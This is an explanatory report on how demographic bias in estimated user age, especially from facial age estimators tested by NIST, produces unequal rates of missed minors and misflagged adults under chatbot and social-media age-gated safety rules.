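# Demographic bias in inferred user age and its effect on age-gated safety

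## What age-gated safety is and the two ways to guess wrong

Age-gated safety means applying different safety rules to minors and adults on the same online service, based on how old the operator believes each user is. Social networks, video sites and AI chatbots all do this. Many now supplement the birth date a user enters with a guess based on the user's face, writing, voice or account activity.

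Suppose a 17-year-old and a 22-year-old each ask the same chatbot how long they can go without food to lose weight. The chatbot gives adults a factual answer with some warnings, but it follows stricter rules for minors, leaving out the details and pointing them to sources of help. Neither user has shown ID, so software estimates their ages to determine which rules apply. If both estimates fall on the correct side of 18, each user gets the answer the operator intended. If the software estimates that the 17-year-old is 20, a minor gets the adult answer. If it estimates that the 22-year-old is 16, an adult gets the minor's answer and must prove their age to get the other one.

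Both kinds of error are bound to occur, because people of the same age do not all look, write or behave alike. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. If the software errs more often for girls than for boys, or tends to judge speakers of one dialect too old and speakers of another too young, then a measure that ought to protect all children protects some of them less and burdens some adults more.

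### Declared, documented and estimated age

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) defines age assurance as the processes and methods "used to verify, estimate or infer the age" or age range of a person, so that an organisation can make decisions that depend on age. More broadly, the term covers any method of establishing a user's age, including the weakest, in which users simply declare a birth date or tick a box. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) leaves declared age out of its survey of methods because it involves no technical identification of minors. Declaring an age is free and reveals little personal information, but a 12-year-old can defeat the check by typing a different year.

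Document checks are at the other extreme. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to show that the document's owner is present. Alternatively, a bank or another institution that already knows the user's age vouches for it. Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance from such checks as high. But some people have no suitable document, and young people are especially likely to lack one. German law, for instance, requires an identity document only from the age of 16. The checker also usually learns much more than the user's age.

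Age estimation falls between these two. It uses a face, a voice, a text or a record of behaviour to produce a probable age, or a probability that the person is under some limit. However accurate it is on average, it cannot establish a birth date, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*. Lueks and colleagues reserve "estimation" for biometric features such as the face and voice, and call a guess from behaviour or uploaded texts "inference". That distinction matters for privacy law and for what users will tolerate, but much less for the fairness of errors. Either kind of guess may be wrong more often for one group than for another, so "age estimation" can reasonably cover both.

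Services commonly combine the methods. Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, planned in 2025 to begin with behavioural analysis and then confirm ages with selfies and government documents, according to PiunikaWeb. The order matters because everyone goes through the first guess without noticing it, but only people it flags as possible minors face the later checks.

### What goes into a guess

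A face estimator uses a photograph or short video selfie to estimate a person's age in years or whether they have passed an age limit. The help pages of large services repeatedly name two suppliers, Yoti and Persona. The gaming site Roblox requires a face check to use its chat, and Ortutay quotes its chief safety officer as saying that the system is accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. The same article mentions users who found the results wrong and experts who are cautious about such tools for women and for certain racial or ethnic groups. These statements are compatible, because a single figure for all users can be correct overall and still not hold for a particular group.

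A voice estimator analyses speech patterns in a recording and returns an age or age band. Lueks and colleagues list this as an available method, but none of the chatbot providers discussed below names it among its signals.

A user's age can be inferred from what they disclose in writing, such as a post about a fifteenth birthday or a mention of being in the ninth grade, and from how they write, meaning their slang, spelling and grammar. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that scans posts, comments, bios and captions for such disclosures. Here too the output is a probable age or the probability of being under a limit. Writing style is more likely than disclosure to cause errors with dialect, because a model that has learned to associate a phrase with teenagers will also apply that association to adults who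 grew up with the phrase.

Account behaviour is the broadest source. Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* mentions a user's searches and the categories of YouTube videos they have watched. Google also considers how long the account has existed and whether it has a payment method. Ortutay reports that Instagram's clues include who a person's friends are and when they log in, so someone who is always offline during the school day looks like a pupil. Models that use account behaviour usually output a category, over or under 18, rather than an age in years. They need an account history, and a new account has very little, which Lueks and colleagues count among the method's weaknesses.

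The sources overlap in practice. Meta also analyses the photos and videos that people post for visual signs that somebody in them is underage. In July 2026 the company added a correction saying that this analysis uses no biometric data and creates no "facial fingerprints". That may answer a privacy objection, but error rates could still differ between demographic groups because the analysis still relies on how people look.

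### What changes for a presumed minor

The restrictions are broadly similar across chatbots. They limit sexual, romantic and violent role play, along with gore, dangerous viral challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting. They also change how the chatbot handles self-harm and suicide, typically by avoiding certain kinds of discussion and directing the user to sources of help. Some services also remove whole features, and some close the account.

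ChatGPT predicts users' ages from account signals. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically places users in a separate teen version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17. OpenAI's descriptions of the restrictions have varied slightly. In January, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed depictions of self-harm among the content OpenAI would reduce. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, does not mention them, but its list gives only examples, and Dawan Africa (2026) reported at the August launch that the teen version had stronger guardrails on suicide and self-harm. The omission therefore does not show that OpenAI has dropped self-harm from the restrictions.

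Meta applies its teen rules to people it suspects are teenagers, even if they claim to be adults. Mosseri and Wang (2025) explain in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that Meta's AI characters should not engage teenagers in age-inappropriate discussion of self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and that teenagers may talk only to characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In a January 2026 update to the article, Meta announced that teenagers, including suspected ones, would temporarily lose access to all AI characters but keep the general assistant.

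Anthropic's chatbot Claude is for adults only and has no teen version. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and restores them if the user passes an age check through Yoti, using a facial age estimate or a document.

Google is a less certain case. When its systems indicate that an account holder may be under 18, Google filters explicit search results and stops personalising advertisements. Its chatbot, Gemini, has additional filters for signed-in minors, partly to prevent it from claiming to be a person or role-playing as a harmful character. But Google does not state in its guide to Gemini that an estimated age, rather than a declared birth date, is enough to turn those filters on.

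Character.AI took the most drastic step among the companion apps. Fortune (2025) reported that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November of that year and introduce age assurance at the same time. It is no longer an ordinary example of a running service, since its maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as KQED reported in *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*

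### Missed minors and misflagged adults

A missed minor is a person under the age limit whom the service treats as an adult. A misflagged adult is an adult whom the service treats as a minor or sends for a further age check.

A missed minor loses whatever protection the safeguards would have provided, though there is reason to doubt how well they work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. On a new account linked to a parent's, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for fifteen minutes about harming herself, and the parent received no alert. Hour-long conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also produced no alert. Fowler adds that some of the guardrails did work. The tests concern what happens after a minor is correctly placed, so they do not bear directly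 on age estimation, but they show that a company's list of safeguards is not enough to judge the harm to a missed minor.

How much a misflagged adult loses depends on the service. On ChatGPT they lose some kinds of content and some features, on Character.AI they lost the main product, and on Claude they lose the entire account until they pass the check. Restoring access usually requires a selfie or an identity document, which many people are reluctant to provide. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government document to a social media company, and an Australian study in which only about 38% of adults felt comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print to prove their age. An adult with no document may have only the selfie option, which relies on a second age estimate that can also be wrong.

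The two errors also differ in who notices them. A misflagged adult notices the restriction and has a motive to appeal, while a missed minor may not notice the error or may welcome it. Appeals therefore correct only one kind of error, and a company that measured its mistakes by successful appeals would leave out every minor it failed to protect. Operators can shift the balance between the errors in advance. OpenAI and Google both apply the safer settings when they are not confident of a user's age, which should protect some minors who would otherwise be missed but misflag more adults.

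The same two errors arise at other age limits. Meta does not allow children under 13 on Instagram or Facebook. It deactivates an account that it judges to belong to such a child, then deletes it unless the holder proves they are old enough. This can wrongly lock out a 14-year-old, who is much less likely than an adult to have a document that proves their age.

The terms "missed minor" and "misflagged adult" are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative," which the literature uses in opposite ways. Meta's August 2026 settlement with American state attorneys general sets goals for the company's false positive rate, and Ortutay explains that a false positive in this agreement is a minor whom the system identifies as over 18. Lueks and colleagues discuss a 17-year-old whom a face estimator takes for 20 or older, and the order of their wording makes this case a false negative. Both usages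 are legitimate, since the positive result is being an adult in the first and being a minor in the second. A promise of "fewer false positives" could therefore mean either better protection for children or less inconvenience for adults.

### What counts as a difference between groups

There is a demographic difference in error when a system makes mistakes at different rates, or in different directions, for people who belong to different groups but are otherwise in the same position. Take a thousand 17-year-olds from each of two groups, and suppose that a service treats 50 of the first thousand as adults and 150 of the second. The second group then has three times the rate of missed minors. (The numbers are invented.)

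A comparison between groups has to compare people of the same true age. A group with many teenagers will have more restricted users even when every guess is right. A group whose minors are mostly 17 will have more missed minors than one whose minors are mostly 13, because 17 is closer to the cutoff. Comparing overall accuracy is also not enough, because a system could be wrong equally often about two groups but guess too old for one and too young for the other. The first group would then have most of the missed minors, and the second would have most of the misflagged adults.

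It also matters which groups a test compared. Sex, region of birth, skin tone, race and dialect are different variables, and researchers obtain them in different ways. Sex and region of birth often come from official forms. Skin tone is a physical property that can vary widely among people born in the same country. Race is a social category that people generally report for themselves, and countries divide it up differently. Dialect is a way of speaking and writing that people learn from the people around them. African American English, for example, is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many but not all Black Americans, and by some other people.

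A woman who grew up in Lagos and a woman who grew up in Atlanta may have the same skin tone, and an American form may well assign them to the same race. But their regions of birth are different, and only the woman from Atlanta is at all likely to speak African American English, though she may not. If a face estimator misjudges the ages of people born in West Africa, that is evidence about how it would judge the Lagos woman's selfie. It is at best weak evidence about the Atlanta woman's selfie, and no evidence about how well a text classifier would estimate her age from her messages.

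## How unequal errors become unequal protection

An estimated age affects a user only when a service compares it with a cutoff. A two-year error can therefore change the outcome for a 17-year-old but not for a 40-year-old. A mathematical model, though simpler than any real system, shows how errors in years lead to missed minors and misflagged adults.

### A model with one cutoff

Age-restricted services that estimate age from faces usually set a challenge age above the legal limit, because the estimates are imprecise. Anyone whose estimated age is below the challenge age needs a further check. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a continuing test series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe 25 as a common challenge age for a limit of 18. This policy is called Challenge-25.

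The model has three terms:

estimated age = a + b + noise

Here a is the person's true age. The group bias b is the average number of years by which the software overestimates the ages of a group's members, and is negative if the software underestimates them. The noise varies from person to person and photograph to photograph. It follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero and standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within s years of a + b.

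A person passes if the estimate reaches the challenge age T, which requires noise of at least T − a − b years. Dividing by s converts this distance into standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations, then:

chance that a minor of age a passes = 1 − Φ((T − a − b)/s)

chance that the check stops an adult of age a = Φ((T − a − b)/s)

The first is the rate of missed minors at that age, and the second is the rate of misflagged adults. NIST publishes measured versions of these rates for individual algorithms, such as the proportion of 17-year-olds whose estimated age is at least 25.

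Age estimates for a single person can show both bias and noise. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. Even the steadiest estimates scattered by about two years, although the camera and pose hardly changed. Nearly all of them were also too high, typically by around five years. The scatter is noise and the consistent overestimation is bias, though here it affects one man rather than a group.

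### Opposite errors with the same average

Set T = 25 and s = 3. Suppose that, on average, the software overestimates ages in group A by two years (b = +2) and underestimates ages in group B by two years (b = −2).

The age estimates for 17-year-olds in group A centre on 19. To pass, they need an estimate of at least 25, which is six years, or two standard deviations, above that centre, and about 2.3% get one. In group B the estimates centre on 15, ten years below the threshold, and only about 0.04% of 17-year-olds pass. The check stops about 63% of 22-year-olds in group A and 95% in group B.

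The usual measure of accuracy, mean absolute error (MAE), does not show this difference. MAE is the average size of the error in years, ignoring its direction, and is 2.9 years in both groups. The signed error, which is the estimated age minus the true age, averages +2 years in group A and −2 in group B. As a result, children in group A lose protection while adults pass more easily, and the reverse happens in group B.

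Which group is worse off depends on how much worse it is to miss a minor than to mistake an adult for one. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* (Allen, McColl and colleagues, 2022), a report for the UK's data protection regulator, classes the adult's loss as inconvenience rather than harm. That seems right for a customer who has to show ID to buy alcohol. It is less convincing on a service such as Claude, where mistaking an adult for a minor closes the account.

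Allen and colleagues recognise that MAE is inadequate on its own and recommend publishing the standard deviation of the absolute errors with it. They compare two technologies that both have an MAE of 2.5 years, and rate the one with a standard deviation of 0.25 years above the one with 1.5 years because its errors are more consistent. But the standard deviation would not separate groups A and B. It is about 2.1 years in both, because taking absolute values discards the direction of the errors. Separating these groups requires signed errors, which Allen and colleagues note elsewhere in the report are helpful for investigating differences between protected groups.

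Measured results show the same weakness in MAE. For girls aged 14 to 17, Hanaoka and colleagues report an MAE of 3.4 years for one algorithm from Innovatrics and for an early one from Yoti. At a challenge age of 25, the first passed 2.4% of the girls and the second 9.0%. (These figures are from the August 2025 edition. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and demographic gaps have since fallen among the newest algorithms.)

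Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, found a similar problem at a different age limit. They built an estimator for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, to flag people whose recorded age looks wrong. Its MAE was 2.94 years, almost the same as in groups A and B. Yet when they used an estimated age of 60 as the cutoff for old-age benefits, the estimator rejected 21.4% of people whose recorded age qualified them.

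### More scatter

Groups can also differ in how widely the estimates scatter, with no bias in either direction. Suppose that b = 0 for two further groups, C and D, but that s is 3 years in group C and 5 in group D. With T still at 25, the model gives these results for all four groups:

| Group | Bias b | Spread s | MAE | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds stopped | 30-year-olds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
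| A | +2 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.3% | 63% | 1% |
| B | −2 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.04% | 95% | 16% |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |
| D | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.5% | 73% | 16% |

The wider scatter in group D harms both children and adults. Compared with group C, the check lets through about fourteen times as many 17-year-olds and stops three times as many 30-year-olds, with no benefit to either age group.

The 22-year-olds are an exception, because the check stops fewer of them in group D. Their typical estimate is below 25, so they pass only when the software overestimates their age by enough, and this happens more often in group D because its estimates are noisier. In general, noise pushes everyone's chance of passing towards one half, which helps people whose typical estimate is below the cutoff and hurts people whose typical estimate is above it.

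*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar result for hiring and university admissions. In its model, each candidate has a true quality, which the selector sees with unbiased noise, and the noise is greater for one group. If the selector takes the highest-scoring candidates and has places for fewer than half, the group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places. If there are places for more than half, it gets less than its share. A group that a system measures less precisely can therefore gain or lose. With a challenge age well above the legal limit, extra noise benefits both young adults and the minors whom the check is meant to stop.

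MAE rises with scatter, from 2.4 years in group C to 4.0 in group D, but the same MAE can result from different mixes of scatter and bias. An unbiased group with a scatter of about 3.6 years would have the same 2.9-year MAE as groups A and B, and 1.4% of its 17-year-olds would pass. The three groups would have identical MAEs but missed-minor rates of 2.3%, 1.4% and 0.04%.

### Ratios, gaps and head counts

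A presentation published by NIST (2022) on a draft standard for biometric testing lists both the difference and the ratio as ways to compare two groups' error rates. These measures can rank the same inequalities in opposite orders. A 17-year-old in group A is about 53 times as likely to pass as one in group B, while the ratio between groups D and C is about 14. But the absolute gap is larger between D and C, at 5.1 percentage points, than between A and B, at 2.2 points.

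A ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The check stops 95% of 22-year-olds in group B and 63% in group A, a ratio of 1.5, but it passes 5% and 37%, a ratio of nearly 8. The gap is 32 percentage points either way. Ratios also tend to grow as errors become rarer. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 would cut the gap between A and B in the share of 17-year-olds it misses from 2.2 points to about 0.13, but would raise the ratio from 53 to more than 180.

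A buyer who compares products only by how equally they treat different groups could choose one that protects every group less well. Hanaoka and colleagues summarise inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which scales the differences by the average rate and so behaves more like a ratio than a gap. For 17-year-olds of both sexes from three regions of birth, an algorithm from Regula had a Gini coefficient of 0.76 and one from Hangzhuo AIlu had 0.15, where lower is more equal. But Regula's algorithm passed at most 7% of the minors in any of the six groups, while Hangzhuo AIlu's passed at least 34% in every group.

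Absolute gaps are not always a better measure than relative ones. If groups A and B are the same size, 98% of the missed 17-year-olds belong to group A, even though the gap of 2.2 points between the groups may sound negligible. Neither measure can replace the two groups' error rates.

In a large service, even small error rates also affect many people. Out of a million 17-year-olds in each group, about 23,000 would pass in group A and 430 in group B. Aadhaar registered 22.4 million new people in a year. In the test by Athar and colleagues, the estimated age differed from the recorded age by at least ten years in 1.5% of cases. At that rate, a year's new registrations would lead to about 330,000 manual reviews. This is only a rough estimate because ages were spread more evenly in the test set than among real applicants.

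Head counts can mislead too when groups differ in size. Suppose a service has 50,000 users aged 17 from group A and a million from group C. It would miss about 1,100 in group A and 3,800 in group C. Most of the missed minors would be in group C, although each minor in group A would be about six times as likely to be missed.

### Where real errors depart from the model

The model uses a single bias and a single spread for each group, but in practice both change with age. Athar and colleagues tested versions of their estimator on Aadhaar photographs and seven public collections and found that they tended to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, with the crossover between 30 and 40. For people under 20, the average overestimate was only 0.3 years on Aadhaar photographs but 5.8 years in one collection of celebrity pictures. The MAE on Aadhaar photographs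 rose from 0.75 years for children up to 5 to 2.07 for ages 15 to 20 and about 3.8 for ages 55 to 65. A bias averaged over all adults may therefore have the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, for the 17-year-olds the service has to assess.

Very large errors are also more common than a normal curve predicts. In the test by Hanaoka and colleagues, an algorithm from Idemia had an MAE of 1.9 years for girls aged 14 to 17. If its errors had followed a normal curve centred on the true age, about 0.04% of 17-year-olds would have passed an age check set at 25, and even fewer of the younger girls. The measured rate for the whole age range was 0.9%, more than twenty times as high. Part of the excess may come from mixing girls from different regions, since the algorithm greatly overestimates the ages of some of them. Athar and colleagues report single errors of several decades, including an estimate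 of 75 for a 16-year-old, although they attribute some of their worst cases to mislabelled pictures or faulty face detection.

The model's smallest numbers are therefore its least reliable. The 0.04% for group B depends entirely on the far end of the curve, and a real system with the same bias and spread would probably miss more of that group's minors. The ratio of 53 is unreliable for the same reason. The direction of the effect is much more reliable, because judging everyone in a group to be older cannot reduce the number of its minors who pass as adults.

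The formula also covers only one attempt. If a service allowed five tries and the noise were independent each time, a 17-year-old in group A would have an 11% chance of passing at least once, instead of 2.3%. Real attempts are not independent, because a teenager who looks young will look young in every photograph. But some of the noise comes from lighting and expression, which the user can change between attempts.

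### When the output is a probability

Software that works from text or account activity often outputs the probability that a user is a minor, rather than an estimated age, and the service applies its teen rules if that probability reaches a cutoff. Without an age estimate, signed error in years and MAE can't be calculated, but bias and scatter have the same consequences as before.

They are easiest to see on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), on which a probability of 50% becomes a score of 0. Let k be the score at the cutoff, m the average score of people of a given age in a given group, and s the spread of their scores. Then:

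chance of missing a minor = Φ((k − m)/s)

chance of misflagging an adult = 1 − Φ((k − m)/s)

In an invented example, 17-year-olds score +1 on average (a 73% chance of being a minor) and 22-year-olds score −2 (12%), with a spread of 1 and a cutoff at 50%. The service misses 16% of the 17-year-olds and misflags 2.3% of the 22-year-olds. If a group's way of writing lowers every score by 1, making its members seem older, the service misses half of its 17-year-olds and misflags only 0.1% of its 22-year-olds. If the group's writing raises every score by 1 instead, the service misses 2.3% of its 17-year-olds and misflags 16% of its 22-year-olds. Doubling the spread without shifting the average harms both ages, because the service then misses 31% of the 17-year-olds and misflags 16% of the 22-year-olds.

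If the software has seldom encountered a group's writing, it may find little evidence of age in their messages and give teenagers and adults alike a probability of around 30% of being minors. The choice of cutoff then determines how the service treats nearly the whole group. A cutoff of 50% would class almost all of them as adults and leave the teenagers unprotected, while a cutoff of 20% would class almost all of them as minors. OpenAI and Google default to safer settings in cases of doubt, which would have the same effect as the lower cutoff.

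## Facial age estimation: measured errors by sex and region of birth

Differences like those between the fictional groups A to D also appear in real software. NIST has been measuring them by sex and region of birth since 2024, in an ongoing test of facial age estimators that uses about 11.5 million photographs.

### How NIST runs the test

Developers send NIST compiled programs, and NIST runs them on photographs from US government files. NIST calls this a "closed box" study, meaning that its researchers examine the age estimates but not how the software produces them. Developers anywhere can enter for free and, according to the NIST evaluation page, may submit a new version every four months. The edition Hanaoka and colleagues updated on 28 August 2025 covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers. A label such as yoti-003 combines the developer's name with a version number.

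The photographs come from four sets:

| Set | Photographs | Ages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 0–99 | US consulates in Mexico |
| Border | 2.7 million | 14–91 | Webcams at US border crossings |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 17–99 | US police bookings |
| Application | 1.1 million | 14–98 | Interviews at US immigration offices |

The application photographs are the best basis for comparing groups. They show people from more than 100 countries, without glasses, and immigration staff take them with standard lighting and a plain background. The border photographs are of poorer quality, with turned heads, bright backgrounds and small faces.

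Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. They group 34 countries into six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, South Asia, South-East Asia and East Asia. They leave out countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and France, where immigration from other continents makes birthplace a poor guide to ethnicity. The proxy is coarse even for the countries they include. The West African region, for example, combines Nigeria, which is home to Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples, with seven more countries.

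Hanaoka and colleagues do not try to infer skin tone. AI researchers often grade it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns in the sun. Hanaoka and colleagues object that the scale measures pigmentation poorly, and that skin colour in a photograph depends on the lighting and the camera. Their main objection is that skin tone is only one of many features an age estimator can use. Cheekbones, jaws, eyebrows and noses also differ between populations, and any of them could affect the estimate.

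The mugshots have race labels, but Hanaoka and colleagues consider them unreliable and ignore them. The test therefore has no separate results for Black Americans or any other ethnic group within the United States.

The main measure for child protection is the missed-minor rate at a given challenge age, which NIST calls the false positive rate. NIST's formula for the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists developed for inequality of income, is:

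G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2M(M − 1)μ)

Here xᵢ is the rate for group i, M is the number of groups and μ is the average of their rates. G is 0 if every group has the same rate and 1 if all the errors occur in a single group.

Hanaoka and colleagues also combine the missed-minor rates for different ages into one weighted score. To set the weights, they assume that 60% of 17-year-olds but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds would try to get past the check. That may be reasonable for a shop selling alcohol. But a chatbot that estimates every user's age can mistake any minor for an adult, including those who aren't trying to pass as one, so the unweighted rates are more relevant.

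### What the test leaves out

An online age check usually asks for a live selfie and may allow another attempt. Hanaoka and colleagues explained in the first edition, in May 2024, that NIST's test excludes these interactive sessions and does not measure the effects of cosmetics or disguises, including make-up a teenager wears to look older. NIST tests prototypes of the age-estimation software, not whole products, so the results also do not cover a service's other checks, such as a request for a document.

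The application photographs also show no one wearing glasses, even though four of the six algorithms in the first edition made larger errors when people wore them.

Children under 14 appear only in the visa photographs from Mexico, so NIST can measure how well an algorithm estimates the ages of Mexican ten-year-olds but cannot compare ten-year-olds from West Africa and Eastern Europe. This gap matters for services with a minimum age of 13, such as Instagram. The results by region apply to the age limit of 18, and they also omit people born in the Middle East, North Africa and Latin America.

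### Girls pass as adults more often than boys

In the August 2025 edition, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17, on application photographs with a challenge age of 25. Yoti-003 had one of the widest relative gaps, passing 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. Regula-000 passed 1.2% of the girls and 0.3% of the boys. The exceptions were daon-000, which passed 9.4% of the boys and 6.7% of the girls, and both algorithms from Neurotechnology. NIST reported that errors were also larger for female faces in its 2014 test and that the reasons are unknown.

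The MAE is usually, but not always, higher for women. Hanaoka and colleagues write in the August 2025 edition that it is higher for women with every algorithm. That was a fair summary of the six algorithms in the first edition, but several newer ones are exceptions. On application photographs of people aged 18 to 30, for example, viante-000 had an MAE of 3.5 years for women and 4.3 for men.

The rates for ages 14 to 17 also depend on who is in the sample, which Hanaoka and colleagues warn is unbalanced by age and sex. Part of the gap could arise because the girls were older on average than the boys. Results for a single year of age avoid this problem. Among 17-year-olds, with the six regions weighted equally, yoti-003 passed about 11% of girls and 2% of boys, so the sample's makeup does not explain its gap. On the same basis, daon-000 passed about 14% of girls and 15% of boys, so its reversal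 almost disappears.

Photograph quality also affects the gap. On border photographs, yoti-003 passed 19.7% of girls and 7.7% of boys aged 14 to 17. The ratio between the sexes fell from seven to about two and a half, but the absolute gap grew from 4.8 to 12 percentage points. Youverse-000 passed more girls than boys on application photographs (5.1% and 2.6%) but more boys than girls on border photographs (24.8% and 14.3%). A service therefore cannot assume that a gap measured on studio-quality portraits will have the same size, or even direction, in its own users' pictures.

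### Region of birth and sex together

Hanaoka and colleagues also divide the application photographs into twelve groups by sex and region of birth. These are the percentages of 17-year-olds that six of the algorithms passed at Challenge-25 in the August 2025 edition:

| Group | regula-000 | yoti-003 | innovatrics-001 | dermalog-001 | daon-000 | neurotechnology-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, West Africa | 9 | 14 | 22 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
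| Girls, East Africa | 7 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 21 | 8 |
| Girls, South Asia | 3 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 9 | 13 |
| Girls, South-East Asia | 2 | 14 | 1 | 20 | 13 | 23 |
| Girls, East Asia | 1.3 | 12 | 1.4 | 14 | 10 | 26 |
| Girls, Eastern Europe | 2 | 5 | 2 | 31 | 3 | 14 |
| Boys, West Africa | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Boys, East Africa | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 | 10 | 23 | 12 |
| Boys, South Asia | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 12 | 19 | 20 |
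| Boys, South-East Asia | 1.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Boys, East Asia | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 7 | 17 | 37 |
| Boys, Eastern Europe | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The missed-minor rate was highest for West African girls with 25 of the 33 algorithms, and for East African girls with another three. It was lowest for East European boys with 25 algorithms. African girls therefore usually lose the most protection and East European boys the least.

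The effect of sex on these results varies by region. With innovatrics-001, the gap between females and males is large for East Africans (17% against 2%) and small for South-East Asians (1% against 0.3%). With daon-000, boys pass more often than girls in South Asia and East Asia, but West African girls pass about twice as often as West African boys. Publishing only one figure for each sex and one for each region would hide both patterns.

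The exceptions to the usual pattern are large. With dermalog-001, East European girls were the worst-protected group, at 31%, while West African girls were among the better protected, at 7%. Replacing it with innovatrics-001 would cut the rate for East European girls to 2% but raise the rate for West African girls to 22%. Changing suppliers can therefore make a service miss more children from some groups, even if the new software is better on average.

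Successive versions from one developer can differ as much as products from different companies. The first Neurotechnology algorithm, from October 2023, passed 84% of West African boys and 76% of East African boys aged 17. The second, from July 2024, passed 10% and 12% of the same groups. The rate for East Asian boys hardly changed, from 36% to 37%, so they became the worst-protected group. The developer removed most of the problem for African boys in nine months, so a fixed property of their faces evidently did not cause the very high rates.

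The Gini coefficients for the twelve groups are 0.71 for innovatrics-001, 0.59 for regula-000, 0.46 for yoti-003 and about 0.3 for the other three algorithms in the table. The coefficient for regula-000 reflects rates of 7% and 9% for African girls and near zero for most boys. The daon-000 algorithm has a much lower coefficient but misses more minors than regula-000 in every group.

### How much weight the small groups can bear

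Each percentage for 17-year-olds is based on between 316 photographs (West African boys) and 1,563 (East Asian boys). Hanaoka and colleagues give a margin of error for every rate. For example, the rate for dermalog-001 on East European girls is 31%, plus or minus 5 points. These margins are 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide as standard errors.

The researchers calculate the 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a sample from a group's photographs, equal in size to the original and allowing repeats, and recalculate the missed-minor rate. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

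The largest differences are far outside these margins. For innovatrics-001, the rate is 17% plus or minus 4 points for East African girls and 2% plus or minus 1 for East African boys, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. The same algorithm's rate for West African girls, 22% plus or minus 4, is not clearly different from the rate for East African girls, so it is safer to say that African girls generally have the highest rates than to rank these two groups of girls.

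Bootstrapping cannot measure uncertainty when a sample contains no errors. No East European boy passed with innovatrics-001, so every resample also gives zero, and Hanaoka and colleagues report "0.000 ± 0.000". By a common rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n when n trials produce no errors. This group has at least 316 photographs, the size of the smallest group, so its true rate could be almost 1%. In a group of about this size, a rate of 0.3% represents a single photograph.

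The Gini coefficient is sensitive to such small numbers. For 17-year-old boys from the six regions, idemia-002 has a coefficient of 0.75, the highest of any algorithm. Its rates are 3% for West Africans and at most 0.6% for everyone else. But 3% of 316 photographs is only nine or ten, and five fewer errors would lower the coefficient to about 0.6. This is not enough evidence for a buyer to reject the algorithm, particularly as it has some of the lowest missed-minor rates in the test.

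The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. With 33 algorithms and twelve groups, there are 396 rates for 17-year-olds, and about 20 of their 95% intervals would miss the true rate by chance alone. An unexpectedly high rate in one small group is more credible if it recurs at neighbouring ages. The high rate for East European girls with dermalog-001 did recur, at 21% for age 16 and 27% for age 18.

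### Who looks older and who looks younger to the software

Since scattered estimates can also produce a high missed-minor rate, only the signed error can establish that the software judges a group too old. Hanaoka and colleagues identify the groups with the highest and lowest average signed error at each year of age. For algorithms from Cognitec and the Czech Technical University (cvut), the extremes on application photographs of people aged 14 to 24 were as follows in the August 2025 edition:

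| Algorithm | Highest signed error | Lowest signed error |
|---|---|---|
| cognitec-000 | West African females (14–21), East African males (22–24) | East European males (14–17), East European females (18–24) |
| cvut-001 | East African females (14–24) | East European males (14–18), East European females (19–24) |
| cvut-002 | West African females (14–21), African males (22–24) | East European males (14–18), South-East and East Asian males (19–21), South-East and East Asian females (22–24) |
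| cvut-003 | West African females (14–23), East African males (24) | East European males (14–19), East Asian males (20–23), East Asian females (24) |

With all four algorithms, African girls seem to get the highest age estimates, relative to their true age, of any group of minors, and East European boys aged 14 to 17 the lowest. This pattern matches the missed-minor rates, which suggests that bias as well as scatter causes them. For dermalog-001, the high rates suggest a different order, in which East European girls are likely to be among the groups with the highest estimates, but a pass rate cannot confirm this.

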